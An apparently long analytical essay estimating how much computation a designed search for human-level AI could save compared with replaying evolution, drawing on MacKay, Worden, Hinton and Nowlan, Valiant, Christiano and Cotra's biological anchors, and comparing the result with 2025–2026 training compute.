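In 1999 the physicist David MacKay published a deliberately crude model of what sex contributes, and repeated it in a 2003 textbook. Each genome is a string of G bits, and its fitness is the number of ones. In every generation the population doubles, and then the less fit half dies. The population gains up to about one bit per generation if mutation alone produces variation, but it can gain on the order of √G bits per generation if parents recombine their genomes.

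Suppose one lineage acquires a useful mutation at position 3 and another acquires one at position 8. Without sex, the lineages compete, and the mutation in the losing lineage disappears unless it happens again in the winner. With sex, a child can inherit both. Selection can then improve every position at once, raising the frequency of each good bit slightly.

The square root comes from the spread of fitness in the population. When half the bits are good, random genomes have a standard deviation of √G/2 in fitness, and removing the lower half raises the average by 0.8 standard deviations. Recombination shuffles the survivors' genes and restores most of the spread, so the next round works almost as well. If p is the fraction of bits that are good, the gain settles at:

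**bits gained per generation ≈ 0.62 × √(G × p × (1 − p))**

The table follows a population that starts with half its bits good and assumes it is large enough not to lose good bits by chance.

| Genome size (bits) | Initial gain per generation with sex | Generations to perfection with sex | Generations at one bit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 31 bits | 250 | 5,000 |
| 10^6 | 310 bits | 2,500 | 500,000 |
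| 10^8 | 3,100 bits | 25,000 | 50 million |

### Disputed speed limits

Shulman and Bostrom mention MacKay's limits as one way to estimate the power of evolutionary search, but biologists disagree about them. Worden (2022) defends a much lower limit in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, which he first published in 1995. He argues that if each mating pair has N offspring on average, a species can gain at most about log2(N/2) bits per generation in the long run, whether or not it reproduces sexually. That is one bit for four offspring and three bits for sixteen. He counts only information expressed in organisms' traits. For example, a population with equal numbers of blue-eyed and brown-eyed members gains one bit once all its members have blue eyes.

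The limit covers the whole organism, so Worden expects the brain's design to gain less than one bit per generation. With 25-year generations, the last two million years of human evolution would then have added fewer than 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes, to that design. At MacKay's rate, the same period would have been long enough to perfect a genome of 10^8 bits, Worden's figure for the human genome.

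Worden's main objection is that MacKay's model adds up the effects of separate genes. In a chain of chemical reactions, every enzyme has to work, so fitness is closer to a product than a sum. An organ such as the eye depends on many parts fitting together, so one wrong detail can make the rest useless.

This objection is weaker than it seems when fitness is a product. In MacKay's model, the fitter half survives, so only the ranking of genomes matters, and a product of positive numbers gives the same ranking as the sum of their logarithms. Worden himself reports that MacKay got the same fast gains in simulations where fitness depended partly on pairs of genes. The objection is much stronger where a single error reduces fitness to zero, because partial progress then gives no advantage and recombination has little to combine.

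Simulations have also cast doubt on the lower limits. The online post *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* used the reasoning that gives three bits for sixteen children. Its addendum reports that a simple simulation of a sexual population did not match the post's result. In a second version of the program, the amount of genetic information the population could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate, so halving the rate quadrupled the amount.

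Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general bound. They measure information by how far selection shifts the outcome of evolution away from what chance alone would produce. Forcing one DNA position to hold a particular letter out of four counts as two bits, and making the letter only slightly more likely counts as a fraction of a bit. For a population of N:

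**information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C**

C measures how unequal the animals' chances of reproducing are. It is one bit if the fitter half all have the same chance of reproducing and the rest have none. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if selection acts on both parents. Earlier limits did not include the factor N, so the new bound can be thousands or millions of times higher.

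A population gets close to the bound only when selection on each gene is weak. If a breeder of 1,000 animals lets only the carrier of one new mutation reproduce, the mutation takes over at once, but C is about 10 bits and the information gained is also about 10 bits, no more than the old limits allowed. Weak selection on many genes is far more efficient. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 organisms with 1,000 genes, each with a good and a bad version. Selection on any one gene was too weak to control it and contributed only 0.088 bits, but together the genes held 88 bits. That corresponds to about 670 good versions per organism, compared with 500 by chance.

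By the same formula, a population of 10,000 with a C of only 0.03 could gain 600 bits per generation. At that rate, it could specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this probably didn't happen, because some selection was probably strong and therefore less efficient, and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

The bound also affects the case for smaller populations, because dividing it by N gives a maximum of k × C bits per candidate at any population size. If intelligence depends on many genes with tiny effects, a large natural population may therefore waste less than it would while waiting for one strongly beneficial mutation to spread. Hledík and colleagues also point out that very harsh selection speeds up progress at first but reduces it in the long run by using up genetic variety.

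### Genomes that produce useful variation

Shulman and Bostrom say that one of nature's inefficiencies is that it doesn't use similarities in the effects of different mutations. But a genome can evolve to reflect such similarities, which makes random mutations more likely to be useful. Biologists call this capacity evolvability.

The World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016) gives the example of limb length. Suppose longer legs would help an animal, but only if all four grow together. If a separate gene controls each leg and the right mutation in any one of them occurs once in 100,000 births, all four occur together once in 10^20 births. If one gene controls all four legs, the single mutation needed occurs once in 100,000 births. The mutations are equally random in both cases, but the way the second genome is organized makes them more likely to produce a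 useful change.

Selection can build such links without foresight. Genes regulate one another, and *How Can Evolution Learn?* (Watson and Szathmáry, 2016) compares these regulatory connections to the connections in a neural network, which training adjusts to increase reward. If animals with matching legs did better in many past environments, selection would have favoured connections that make legs change together. When conditions change again, even in a new way, those connections make a well-proportioned animal more likely. Watson and Szathmáry argue that formal links between evolution and learning theory might explain how evolvability arises. They present this as their opinion, and the advantage over random variation has not yet been measured.

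Past selection can also hinder later adaptation. For example, a genome that always lengthens all four legs together makes it harder to evolve a bat, whose front limbs became wings while its back legs stayed short.

A toy model illustrates how much the encoding could matter. Raj (2012), in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, considers an asexual search that must change up to R bits at once to find a better design. The search tests all 2^R combinations at each step, and each test includes a period of learning. If the final design has 400 million bits, R is 30 and a full test lasts 25 years, the search takes 1.7 × 10^17 years of testing. Testing a billion candidates in parallel would reduce this to 170 million years.

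Raj chose these inputs for illustration, so the agreement with evolutionary timescales is not evidence for the model. But in his formula, the total is very sensitive to R. An encoding that reduced R from 30 to 20 would make the search 680 times shorter, and one that increased R to 40 would make it 770 times longer. In the limb example, linking the legs reduces the number of changes needed at once from four to one.

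Most genetic algorithms can't improve this way, because their encoding and mutation rules never change. Hannun suggests that poor choices of these fixed parts may explain why evolutionary algorithms had contributed little to the best machine learning systems by 2021.

### Learning as a guide to evolution

Animals don't genetically pass on what they learn, but learning can still change which genes spread. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin described this in 1896, and it became known as the Baldwin effect. Hinton and Nowlan demonstrated it with a small simulation in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987).

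Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one of the 2^20, or 1,048,576, arrangements is useful. Each connection has a gene with three versions, which make the connection present, absent or adjustable. During its life, an organism tries random settings of its adjustable connections and keeps the useful arrangement if it finds it. Each generation has 1,000 organisms, and each organism makes up to 1,000 attempts. The sooner an organism succeeds, the more likely it is to become a parent, with a fitness of 20 for immediate success and 1 for failure.

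Without learning, a nearly correct genome scores no better than a completely wrong one, so selection has nothing to guide it toward the solution. Learning makes average fitness rise as genomes get closer to the solution. The table gives the average fitness of an organism whose inherited connections are all correct and whose remaining connections are adjustable.

| Connections left to learning | Average fitness |
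|---|---|
| 20 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 |
| 0 | 20 |

Selection therefore favours genomes that fix more connections correctly. But Hinton and Nowlan found very little selection pressure to fix the last few, since leaving five connections adjustable reduces fitness by only 3%.

The populations with learning solved the problem after producing far fewer than a million organisms, while the same search without learning never solved it. Sex hindered the search without learning, because a rare organism with the right genes would usually mate with one that lacked them, and their offspring would lose the combination. Recombination looks so favourable in MacKay's model because the model has no such combinations.

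Learning reduces the number of organisms needed by more than it reduces the computation. At the start, half of the genes were adjustable and the rest were equally likely to be right or wrong, so any one attempt had a 1 in 2^20 chance of being correct. The first generation made about a million attempts, enough for roughly one success, which is about the same as blind guessing. Learning added a way to preserve that success and build on it. Hinton and Nowlan say that a learning trial can help the search almost as much as producing and testing a new organism, and that it takes much less time and energy.

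A full replay of evolution includes all of this learning. A designer who tests each candidate for an hour instead of a lifetime cuts some of the useful learning attempts along with the waste. If only a long period of learning can reveal that a design is close to a good one, short tests will not distinguish it from a bad design, and the search will have nothing to guide it toward the good one.

Hinton and Nowlan note that the effect matters only where natural selection would otherwise have little partial progress to act on. If small inherited improvements already lead smoothly to better brains, learning adds little guidance. The organisms in their model also have to recognise the good arrangement when they find it, and that ability must have evolved earlier.

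### What evolution cannot find

Results from computer science limit how good a search natural selection can be. In *Evolvability* (2009), Leslie Valiant treated evolution as a restricted form of learning. In his model, an organism meets situations described by n yes-or-no features, each situation has a best response, and fitness depends on how often the organism responds correctly. In every generation, selection compares a limited number of mutants, using a limited amount of experience, and keeps one that does measurably better, if any does. Valiant called a type of behaviour evolvable if the generations, mutants and experience it requires grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n^3. A requirement that grows like 2^n soon becomes impossible to meet as n increases.

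Some simple rules pass this test. If situations are evenly distributed, evolution can find the rule "respond when all of these particular features are present", because adding or removing one feature changes the score. Evolution fails on parity, where the right response depends on whether an odd or even number of certain features is present. This is because an organism that uses all but one of the relevant features is right exactly half the time, no better than guessing.

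Vitaly Feldman showed in *Evolvability from Learning Algorithms* (2008) that evolution, as Valiant models it, can find exactly the rules that a certain kind of learner can. The learner can propose a rule and find out approximately how well it correlates with the right answers, but it never sees an individual case. With a suitable encoding and suitable mutations, evolution can imitate any efficient learner of this kind, which is far more than most genetic algorithms can do. But no encoding lets it use information from individual cases.

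Parity shows how large that disadvantage can be. With 100 features there are about 10^30 possible sets of relevant ones, and evolution can do little better than try them blindly. A program given individual cases with the correct answers can treat each case as an equation and solve around a hundred of them together in about a million operations. That is a gain of at least 24 orders of magnitude. But neural networks trained with gradients also do poorly on parity, so current machine learning methods would not achieve this gain.

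A gain of this kind probably isn't available for intelligence. Evolution produced human brains, so unless it was extraordinarily lucky, a search of its kind must have been able to find the steps. Some entirely different method may reach human intelligence more easily, but parity gives no reason to expect that.

Artem Kaznatcheev's *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019) proves that some populations do not quickly reach a peak, a design that no single mutation improves. This can happen even where there is only one peak and an upward path always exists, because the path can be so winding that the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of genes. Biologists had generally assumed that populations reach a nearby peak fairly quickly. A designer who could see how fitness varies across possible designs might find a shorter route.

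On some more rugged landscapes, no evolutionary process can find any peak in a feasible time. This result depends on a widely believed but unproven conjecture about computation, and it also applies to designed searches. Where it holds, engineers would not reach a peak faster than nature, though they might still make faster progress on the way up.

### Does artificial evolution level off?

If peaks are out of reach, a population can go on improving indefinitely, as bacteria seem to do. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski reported in 2013 that fitness was still rising after 50,000 generations in a laboratory experiment with 12 populations of *E. coli*. The increase had slowed, but a curve with no upper limit fitted the data better than one that levels off.

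Simulated evolution often stops simply because it runs out of things to reward. Once a program in the Avida experiment performed all nine logic functions, it could gain only by copying itself more efficiently. Similarly, Hannun says that machine learning systems that train by competing with themselves usually settle into a fixed state if the range of possible models and the data stay the same.

In 1998, Bedau, Snyder and Packard compared computer models with the fossil record by measuring how many new, lasting adaptations kept appearing. They found no limit to this activity in the fossils, but did not find the same in the models. A later simulation called Geb, in which creatures controlled by neural networks compete, passed a version of the test.

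Geb also shows how much computation continued growth in complexity can take. In *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* (2019), Alastair Channon ran it for up to billions of reproductions. Complexity levelled off when he increased only the size of the world, which limits the population, or only the number of neurons allowed per creature. When he increased both, complexity kept rising, but only logarithmically, so each tenfold increase in population and neurons added the same amount. If a search for intelligence behaved like this, each further gain of that size would take at least ten times as many candidates as the one before.

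More recent systems start from much richer material. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a programming assistant, built on a language model, that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of earlier versions. Over 80 rounds, its success rate on a set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. It improved less when run without the archive or without the ability to improve the part that does the rewriting. Eighty rounds are too few to show whether improvement would continue, and the underlying language model stayed the same throughout, which may also limit how far the system can improve.

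### The effect on the efficiency gain

A naive design loses more from leaving out some features than others, and some of the losses are easy to avoid. Leaving out sex could slow a search by a factor of up to about 3,000 for a genome of 10^8 bits, if MacKay's assumptions hold. Recombination takes only a few lines of code, but it helps only if the encoding is suitable. For example, two neural networks can do the same job with their neurons in a different order, so a child that takes half its connections from each may not work. Learning is also easy to include, since most AI systems already learn, but it makes every test longer.

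A poor encoding is harder to fix and could do more damage. In Raj's model, an encoding that requires 50 simultaneous changes instead of 30 makes the search about 630,000 times longer. That is nearly six orders of magnitude, more than the two to four that gradients appear to have saved when Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch. A designer who used that encoding in an otherwise efficient search could easily need more computation than a plain replay.

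Given these findings, a competent designer would still keep most of the gains from selecting directly for intelligence and from using cleaner tests. The gain from replacing random mutation would be smaller, because evolved genomes already turn random mutations into better candidates than a naive encoding would. How much smaller depends on how much better those candidates are, which neither the models nor the simulations measure for brains. Letting the encoding evolve, as Hannun proposes, would recover some of that lost gain. But an encoding can be judged only by the candidates it produces over many generations, so finding a better one adds another outer search around the two that already exist in nature.

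## Can the gains be added up or bounded?

If the savings were independent and each had a known size, adding their orders of magnitude would give the total gain. Shulman and Bostrom did not attempt this. They thought it plausible that avoiding nature's inefficiencies would save many orders of magnitude, but they found no basis for saying how many, and wrote that the savings "could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude".

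These numbers are examples, not limits, and they lead to very different conclusions. With the low end of their range corrected, a plain replay of evolution in one year needs 10^34 to 10^44 FLOP per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10^16, so it was too slow by 18 to 28 orders of magnitude. A gain of 5 orders of magnitude would have left it at least 13 short, and a gain of 10 at least 8 short. With a gain of 25, it could have run the search with the simpler neuron models but would have been a thousand times too slow for the most detailed one.

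### Christiano's list

Two years later, Christiano estimated several savings in his comment in KatjaGrace's reading group. He started from the estimate in Bostrom's book of 10^30 to 10^40 FLOP per second for a year. He assumed that a successful project would be worth about $500 billion, enough to pay for roughly 10,000 very large supercomputers for a year. Together they would run at about 10^20 FLOP per second, leaving a gap of 10 to 20 orders of magnitude. At the then-current rate of hardware progress, the gap would shrink to 5 to 15 orders of magnitude in 35 years, though he expected progress to slow.

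| Saving | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Gradients instead of trial and error | Up to 10 |
| An hour's test instead of a natural life | About 5 |
| Better mutation rates, better choice of mutations, and fitness estimates that use past results | "A few" |

If "a few" means three, the list adds up to 18, enough to close all but the top of the gap. But the list makes more sense as a set of savings that could be that large, since Christiano did not present it as a forecast. He called the gap sensible as a best guess and asked how it might turn out to be much smaller. He concluded that a clean theoretical understanding of evolution might make the project tractable with 2014 computers, and gave this a probability of more than 1%. If 10, 5 and 3 had been his best estimates and he had simply added them, he should have put the probability well above one half.

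Some participants argued for a lower estimate and others for a higher one. torekp thought that Christiano had understated the third saving, because a computer search can kill off most of its candidates for the sake of later ones, while a natural population can't survive such losses. leplen objected that the 10^30 to 10^40 covered only the neurons and left out the fitness function, supposedly the part that takes the most computation. This partly misreads Shulman and Bostrom, who counted neurons as a measure of the work in testing fitness, though they did leave out bodies and surroundings. leplen also doubted that anyone could put a cash value on the result.

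A third participant, Jeff_Alexander, warned that large software projects usually need more time and money than planned. KatjaGrace replied that this might add a factor of two, which hardly matters when the estimate is uncertain by many orders of magnitude. That seems right for ordinary overruns, but it would not apply if one of the listed savings turned out not to work at all.

### Savings that overlap or depend on each other

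Gradients and better-chosen mutations both reduce the number of useless changes a search has to test. Suppose a candidate has 10,000 adjustable numbers, and only one of them would improve it if changed. Random mutation needs 10,000 tests on average to find it. A program that has learned which kinds of change tend to help might need only 100 tests, a 100-fold gain. A gradient identifies the right number with about as much computation as three tests, a gain of about 3,300-fold.

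The two gains can't simply be multiplied, because better guesses about which number to change don't help a search that already has the gradient. Using both methods still takes three tests' worth of computation, so the total gain stays at 3.5 orders of magnitude, whereas multiplying would give 5.5, or a factor of 330,000. If the first and third items on Christiano's list overlapped completely, his total would fall from 18 orders to 15.

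A saving may also apply to only part of the search. Suppose gradients reduce 99.9% of the computation by ten orders of magnitude but don't help with the remaining 0.1%, which tries changes that have no gradient, such as adding a new type of cell. The whole search would still need about a thousandth of the original computation. For gradients to save the full ten orders of magnitude, the part they can't help with would have to be less than a ten-billionth of the original computation.

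Other savings are larger in combination. If each step of learning magnifies an effect by 1%, the effect grows only 2.7-fold over 100 steps, but over 10,000 steps it grows so much that the gradient is useless. A shorter test could therefore make gradients usable where they would otherwise fail, and the two together would save more than the sum of their separate savings. So Christiano's 18 is neither a maximum nor a minimum, even if every figure in the list is right.

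Experiments support much smaller numbers. Gradients seem to have saved two to four orders of magnitude when Sarkar and colleagues trained a small network from scratch, and methods for shortening or skipping tests have typically saved between 0.5 and 1.5 orders of magnitude. Together these come to roughly three to five orders of magnitude. But the experiments used small networks and short tests, which left little room for larger savings, so this total reflects what engineers have demonstrated more than what a search for intelligence could gain.

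### Errors that rise and fall together

Even without any overlap, the uncertainty of the total depends on whether the estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose the three savings are 10, 5 and 3 orders of magnitude, with standard deviations of 3, 2 and 1. The total is 18 in every case. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is:

**√(3² + 2² + 1²) = 3.7 orders of magnitude**

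If the errors are perfectly correlated, the standard deviation is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. If each pair has a correlation of 0.5, it is 5. The probabilities in the table assume that the errors follow a bell curve.

| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the total | Chance of a gain below 10 | Chance of a gain above 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5.5% | 8.1% |
| 1 | 6 | 9.1% | 12% |

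A gain below 10 is nearly six times more likely if the errors are perfectly correlated than if they are independent, and a gain above 25 is four times more likely. Overlap, by contrast, lowers the total itself.

There are good reasons to expect the gains to be somewhat correlated. If a smooth path of small improvements leads to intelligence, gradients can follow it, early test results are likely to predict later ones, and a model can learn which changes help. If the path has many gaps and dead ends, all three gains shrink. The gains from gradients and from better-chosen mutations also both depend on how well natural selection searches. Anyone who assumes that the errors in the separate estimates are independent and will tend to cancel will therefore be too confident about the total.

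### The least that a search has to run

We can put a rough ceiling on the total gain without estimating each saving separately, because any search has to run its final candidate at least once to find out whether it works.

Shulman and Bostrom's replay covers 10^25 neurons for a billion years. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons, so one brain would take 10^23 years to produce as much neural activity. This comparison holds for any neuron model, provided the designed search uses the same one. At Cotra's estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second for a human brain, her total of 10^41 FLOP equals 3 × 10^18 years of one brain's activity. The table shows how much human brain activity would remain after each gain.

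| Gain (orders of magnitude) | Left from Shulman and Bostrom's replay | Left from Cotra's total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10^18 years | 3 × 10^13 years |
| 10 | 10^13 years | 3 × 10^8 years |
| 15 | 10^8 years | 3,000 years |
| 20 | 1,000 years | 12 days |
| 25 | 4 days | 10 seconds |

Suppose the finished design needs as much computation per second as a brain and, like a person, takes 25 years to mature. A search that found it at the first attempt would use about 22 orders of magnitude less computation than Shulman and Bostrom's replay, or 17 less than Cotra's total. If the search had to raise a thousand candidates, each saving would be three orders smaller. Reducing Cotra's total by Christiano's 18 orders would leave enough computation for about three years of brain activity, too little to raise even one candidate.

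A gain of 25 would therefore require an artificial mind that needs far less computation than a brain or learns far faster than a child. Engineers might achieve either, so the limit isn't strict. But most of the extra gain would then come from a more efficient design rather than a better way of searching for it.

### Cotra's genome anchor

Cotra's report includes a second estimate, the genome anchor, that implies a size for the gain. It assumes that a transformative model would have about as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes, around 7.5 × 10^8. The intuition is that evolution searched through compact genomes that produce large brains, rather than through all possible large brains, and that researchers may be able to do the same.

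The anchor combines this number with two others. Cotra assumed that the model would run at 10^16 FLOP for each second of its experience, ten times her estimate for a brain, to allow for designs that are less efficient than nature's. She also assumed that it would take between one and 32 years of experience to find out whether a change to the model had improved it. The midpoint on a scale of orders of magnitude is a little over five years, or 1.7 × 10^8 seconds, and each such period counts as one piece of training data. With one piece of data per parameter, the total is:

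**7.5 × 10^8 pieces × 1.7 × 10^8 seconds × 10^16 FLOP per second ≈ 1.3 × 10^33 FLOP**

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, gives the median as about 10^33 in its summary of the report. Cotra gave about 3 × 10^33. She estimated the amount of data using a rule she had fitted to existing networks, and she used a range of values for each input, so the simple multiplication should not match her figure exactly.

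The evolution anchor is 10^41 FLOP, so the genome anchor implies an efficiency gain of 7.5 orders of magnitude, or 8 with Epoch AI's rounder figure. Epoch AI explains the difference by noting that the genome anchor assumes a search with gradients, which would be far more efficient than evolution.

This implied gain is the net result of running 22 orders of magnitude fewer tests and using almost 15 orders of magnitude more compute on each. If each of Cotra's nematodes lived for three days, the evolution anchor would cover about 4 × 10^31 lives at 3 × 10^9 FLOP each. The genome anchor's median covers about 2 × 10^9 tests, but each one runs a model the size of a human brain for five years and takes nearly 2 × 10^24 FLOP. A search that began with small brains, as evolution did, might avoid some of that extra compute. The genome anchor may therefore understate the possible gain, assuming that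 such a large reduction in the number of tests is achievable at all.

Cotra doubted that it was. The neural networks of 2020 typically performed 1 to 100 operations per parameter for each input. A model with as few parameters as the genome would perform millions per parameter, so its designers would have to specify much more of its workings themselves. She reasoned that if such compact designs were easy to find, researchers would already be using them to save computation. She also saw very little evidence that gradient methods could search among them. If those methods failed, the model would probably need more data per parameter, and the implied gain would shrink.

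She tested the hypothesis on mice, whose genome is about as large as ours. Training a mouse-sized model with 7.5 × 10^8 parameters on one hour of experience per parameter would take 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which she estimated would cost $2.25 million. Despite various attempts, nobody had by then trained a model that could learn complex new games within several minutes of experience, and she considered this substantial evidence against the hypothesis. A later success with a much larger network would not support the hypothesis, because it would not show that so few parameters are enough.

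Cotra found another reading more plausible, though she was somewhat sceptical of it too. On this reading, the trained model is an ordinary large network, and the genome only indicates how many of its lessons have to last for years. The implied gain therefore depends on a guess about how much of intelligence needs slow feedback. She gave the genome and evolution anchors a weight of 10% each in her forecast.

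The implied gain also changes with the inputs. Cotra allowed about three orders of magnitude of uncertainty either side of the parameter count. If data requirements grow in proportion to parameters, this alone would move the gain from 7.5 orders to anywhere between 4.5 and 10.5. Changing the baseline instead gives a gain of 6.8 orders with the 2 × 10^40 FLOP that Ahuja and Schmidt reported as one of their upper limits, and 11 with Shulman and Bostrom's simple neuron model. All these figures follow from the assumption that a genome-sized set of parameters could be trained about as easily as a network of the same size, not from measurements of a search.

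### Counting the bits in a genome

The size of the genome also limits how much design an animal can inherit. The human genome has about three billion letters, and each letter is one of four, so the genome can hold at most six billion bits. Raj cites estimates that 200 to 800 million of those bits are useful, and only some of the useful bits concern the brain.

If a search has to discover those bits by testing candidates, a rough cost is:

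**cost = (bits in the inherited design ÷ bits learned per test) × FLOP per test**

A test that can only be passed or failed provides one bit at most, and only if both results were equally likely beforehand. If a candidate passes with probability p, the average information is:

**−p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p)**

When one candidate in 1,000 passes, a pass/fail test provides an average of 0.011 bits of information, because the result is nearly always the expected failure. When one in a million passes, the average is about 0.00002 bits.

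The next table is an illustration, not an estimate. The first row assumes that the brain's inherited design takes 400 million bits and that each test yields one bit and runs for an hour at 10^15 FLOP per second. Each later row changes one assumption, except the last, which combines three unfavourable ones. The last column compares the result with the evolution anchor.

| Assumption | Total (FLOP) | Gain (orders of magnitude) |
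|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.4 × 10^27 | 13.8 |
| 200 million bits | 7 × 10^26 | 14.1 |
| Six billion bits, the whole genome | 2 × 10^28 | 12.7 |
| 1,000 bits per test | 1.4 × 10^24 | 16.8 |
| One candidate in 1,000 passes | 1.3 × 10^29 | 11.9 |
| One candidate in a million passes | 7 × 10^31 | 9.2 |
| A test lasts 25 years | 3 × 10^32 | 8.5 |
| Whole genome, one pass in a million, 25-year tests | 2 × 10^38 | 2.7 |

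The number of bits matters least. Multiplying it by thirty changes the result by only 1.5 orders of magnitude, whereas the length of the test and the information it yields can each change the result by five or more. Knowing exactly how much of the genome builds the brain would therefore narrow the range only a little.

At 10^15 FLOP per second, Raj's own total of 1.7 × 10^17 years of testing comes to about 5 × 10^39 FLOP, only 20 times less than the evolution anchor. The total is so high because his search tries about a billion combinations to gain 30 bits, or 0.00000003 bits per test. Raj also assumed that tests get longer as the design grows, so the total rises with the square of the number of bits. Doubling the design to 800 million bits would quadruple the total, to more than a fifth of the evolution anchor.

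The formula is not a strict limit in either direction. A search might need far fewer bits than the genome holds, because many different genomes would work equally well. The number needed depends on how rare working designs are. If one genome in 2^1,000,000 produced human-level intelligence, a search would need to learn only a million bits, however long the genome was. An artificial design might also be much shorter or longer than the natural one, as Raj points out. A designer who already knows part of the answer doesn't have to discover that part, and detailed feedback can provide far more than one bit per test.

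In other ways the formula is too optimistic. It assumes that a search can use every bit of information it gains, which is rarely true. A perfect set of yes-or-no questions would identify a string of twenty binary digits in 20 tests, but the step-by-step search for twenty ones needs about 59, or half a million if partial progress earns no credit. The genome also works only inside a cell that can read it and an environment the animal can learn from, and the count includes neither, though a designer has to provide both.

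### Yudkowsky on evolution and engineering

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compared evolution and engineering stage by stage but did not estimate a total. He imagined two curves showing how hard it is to reach each level of intelligence, one for natural selection and one for human engineers. He argued that the engineers' curve should stay lower because foresight and abstract reasoning can get designers past points where random mutation gets stuck.

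Yudkowsky's example is the freely rotating wheel. Wheels are efficient, but evolution has produced them only a handful of times, including in the molecule ATP synthase, because a partly formed wheel is seldom useful to an animal. An engineer can imagine the whole wheel and build it. On this view, the efficiency gain is greater than one at every stage. This is consistent with the finding that a naive genetic algorithm might do worse than nature, since engineers don't have to use one. But Yudkowsky strongly expected the relation between the curves to hold and did not prove it, and it places no upper limit on the gain.

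Yudkowsky also identified a delay that designers could avoid. A mutation that depends on another has to wait for that one to spread, and a mutation with a 3% advantage takes about 875 generations to spread through half a million individuals. He put a few hundred thousand generations between humans and their common ancestor with chimpanzees. If each step had to wait for the previous one to finish spreading, 300,000 generations would allow only about 340 steps in sequence, although any number of independent improvements could spread alongside them. He thought this limit might explain why human brains look so much like enlarged chimpanzee brains.

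An engineer can add the next improvement as soon as the last one works, without waiting for it to spread through a population. This could save hundreds of generations per step, but it overlaps with the saving from smaller populations, since both reduce the number of lives lived while a mutation spreads.

The two curves may also have different shapes, in which case the gain differs between stages. Yudkowsky imagined engineers taking 80 years to build AI at the level of *Homo erectus*, an early human species, and another 90 to reach the level of modern humans. Nervous systems took nearly 600 million years to reach the first level and about 1.8 million more to reach the second. The engineers would therefore be about 7.5 million times faster than evolution in the first stage but only about 20,000 times faster in the second.

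Yudkowsky accepted that this could happen but said he would be astonished if it did. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain structure, so someone who could build the shared part should not struggle with the comparatively small rest. If he is right, the gain over the long first stretch is a reasonable guide to the gain over the second. In the scenario he would find astonishing, the first gain would overstate the second by a factor of nearly 400.

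## What do today's AI systems show about the size of the gain?

Engineers have built systems with broad abilities using about 14 orders of magnitude less computation than Cotra's estimate for evolution. This difference is not a direct measurement of the efficiency gain, because a gain compares two searches that reach the same result, and today's models differ from human minds in important ways. Their training also began with text that humans had written.

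### The size of the gap

The largest known training run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, and produced Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in 2025. Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP for evolution is 2 × 10^14 times larger, a gap of 14.3 orders of magnitude. The gap is almost 18 orders of magnitude for Shulman and Bostrom's replay with simple neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives Cotra's evolution anchor as 10^45, which would also make her gap about 18 orders of magnitude, but her inputs multiply to 10^41.

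Newer models have probably taken more computation to train than Grok 4. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Companies often publish too little to check this, and for some models Epoch AI has to infer the computation from test scores.

Hardware limits how far off the estimate for recent models can be. The largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. These chips would perform about 8 × 10^27 FLOP if they ran at 35% of that peak for a year. That is 13 orders of magnitude below Cotra's total for evolution, so uncertainty about evolution matters much more than uncertainty about recent models.

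### How close the systems come to human ability

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new models in November 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's own results for Claude Fable 5.2. The model scored 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that an OpenAI security model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser.

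OpenAI's Noam Brown claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra surpasses top human intelligence in some domains. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi agreed that it solves extremely hard problems but found that it has great difficulty working out what the user wants.

The models also do badly on some professional work. Kan, Megalaa and Dylan Patel tested them in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, and the best model scored 12% (*GDPx*, 2026). Later that month, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but judged it bad at software engineering (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). The 12% score does not show how far the models are from human level, since hardly anyone could do expert work in all 11 fields.

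Much of what evolution produced was the control of bodies, and machines can still do only a narrow range of physical tasks. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. Sorting is useful, but it is a small fraction of what an ordinary mammal can do with its body.

Today's models know more than any person but fail at things most people find easy, so the gap of 14 orders of magnitude is between two results that only partly overlap.

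### Experiments that the final run leaves out

The final training run is the last step of a search that people carried out. Before it, a company tests designs at smaller scales, generates artificial training data and trains models it never releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final runs of released models made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development in 2024. They put the share at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies.

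Counting everything besides the final training run would multiply the cost by four to ten. The multiplier is probably smaller in FLOP than in dollars, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

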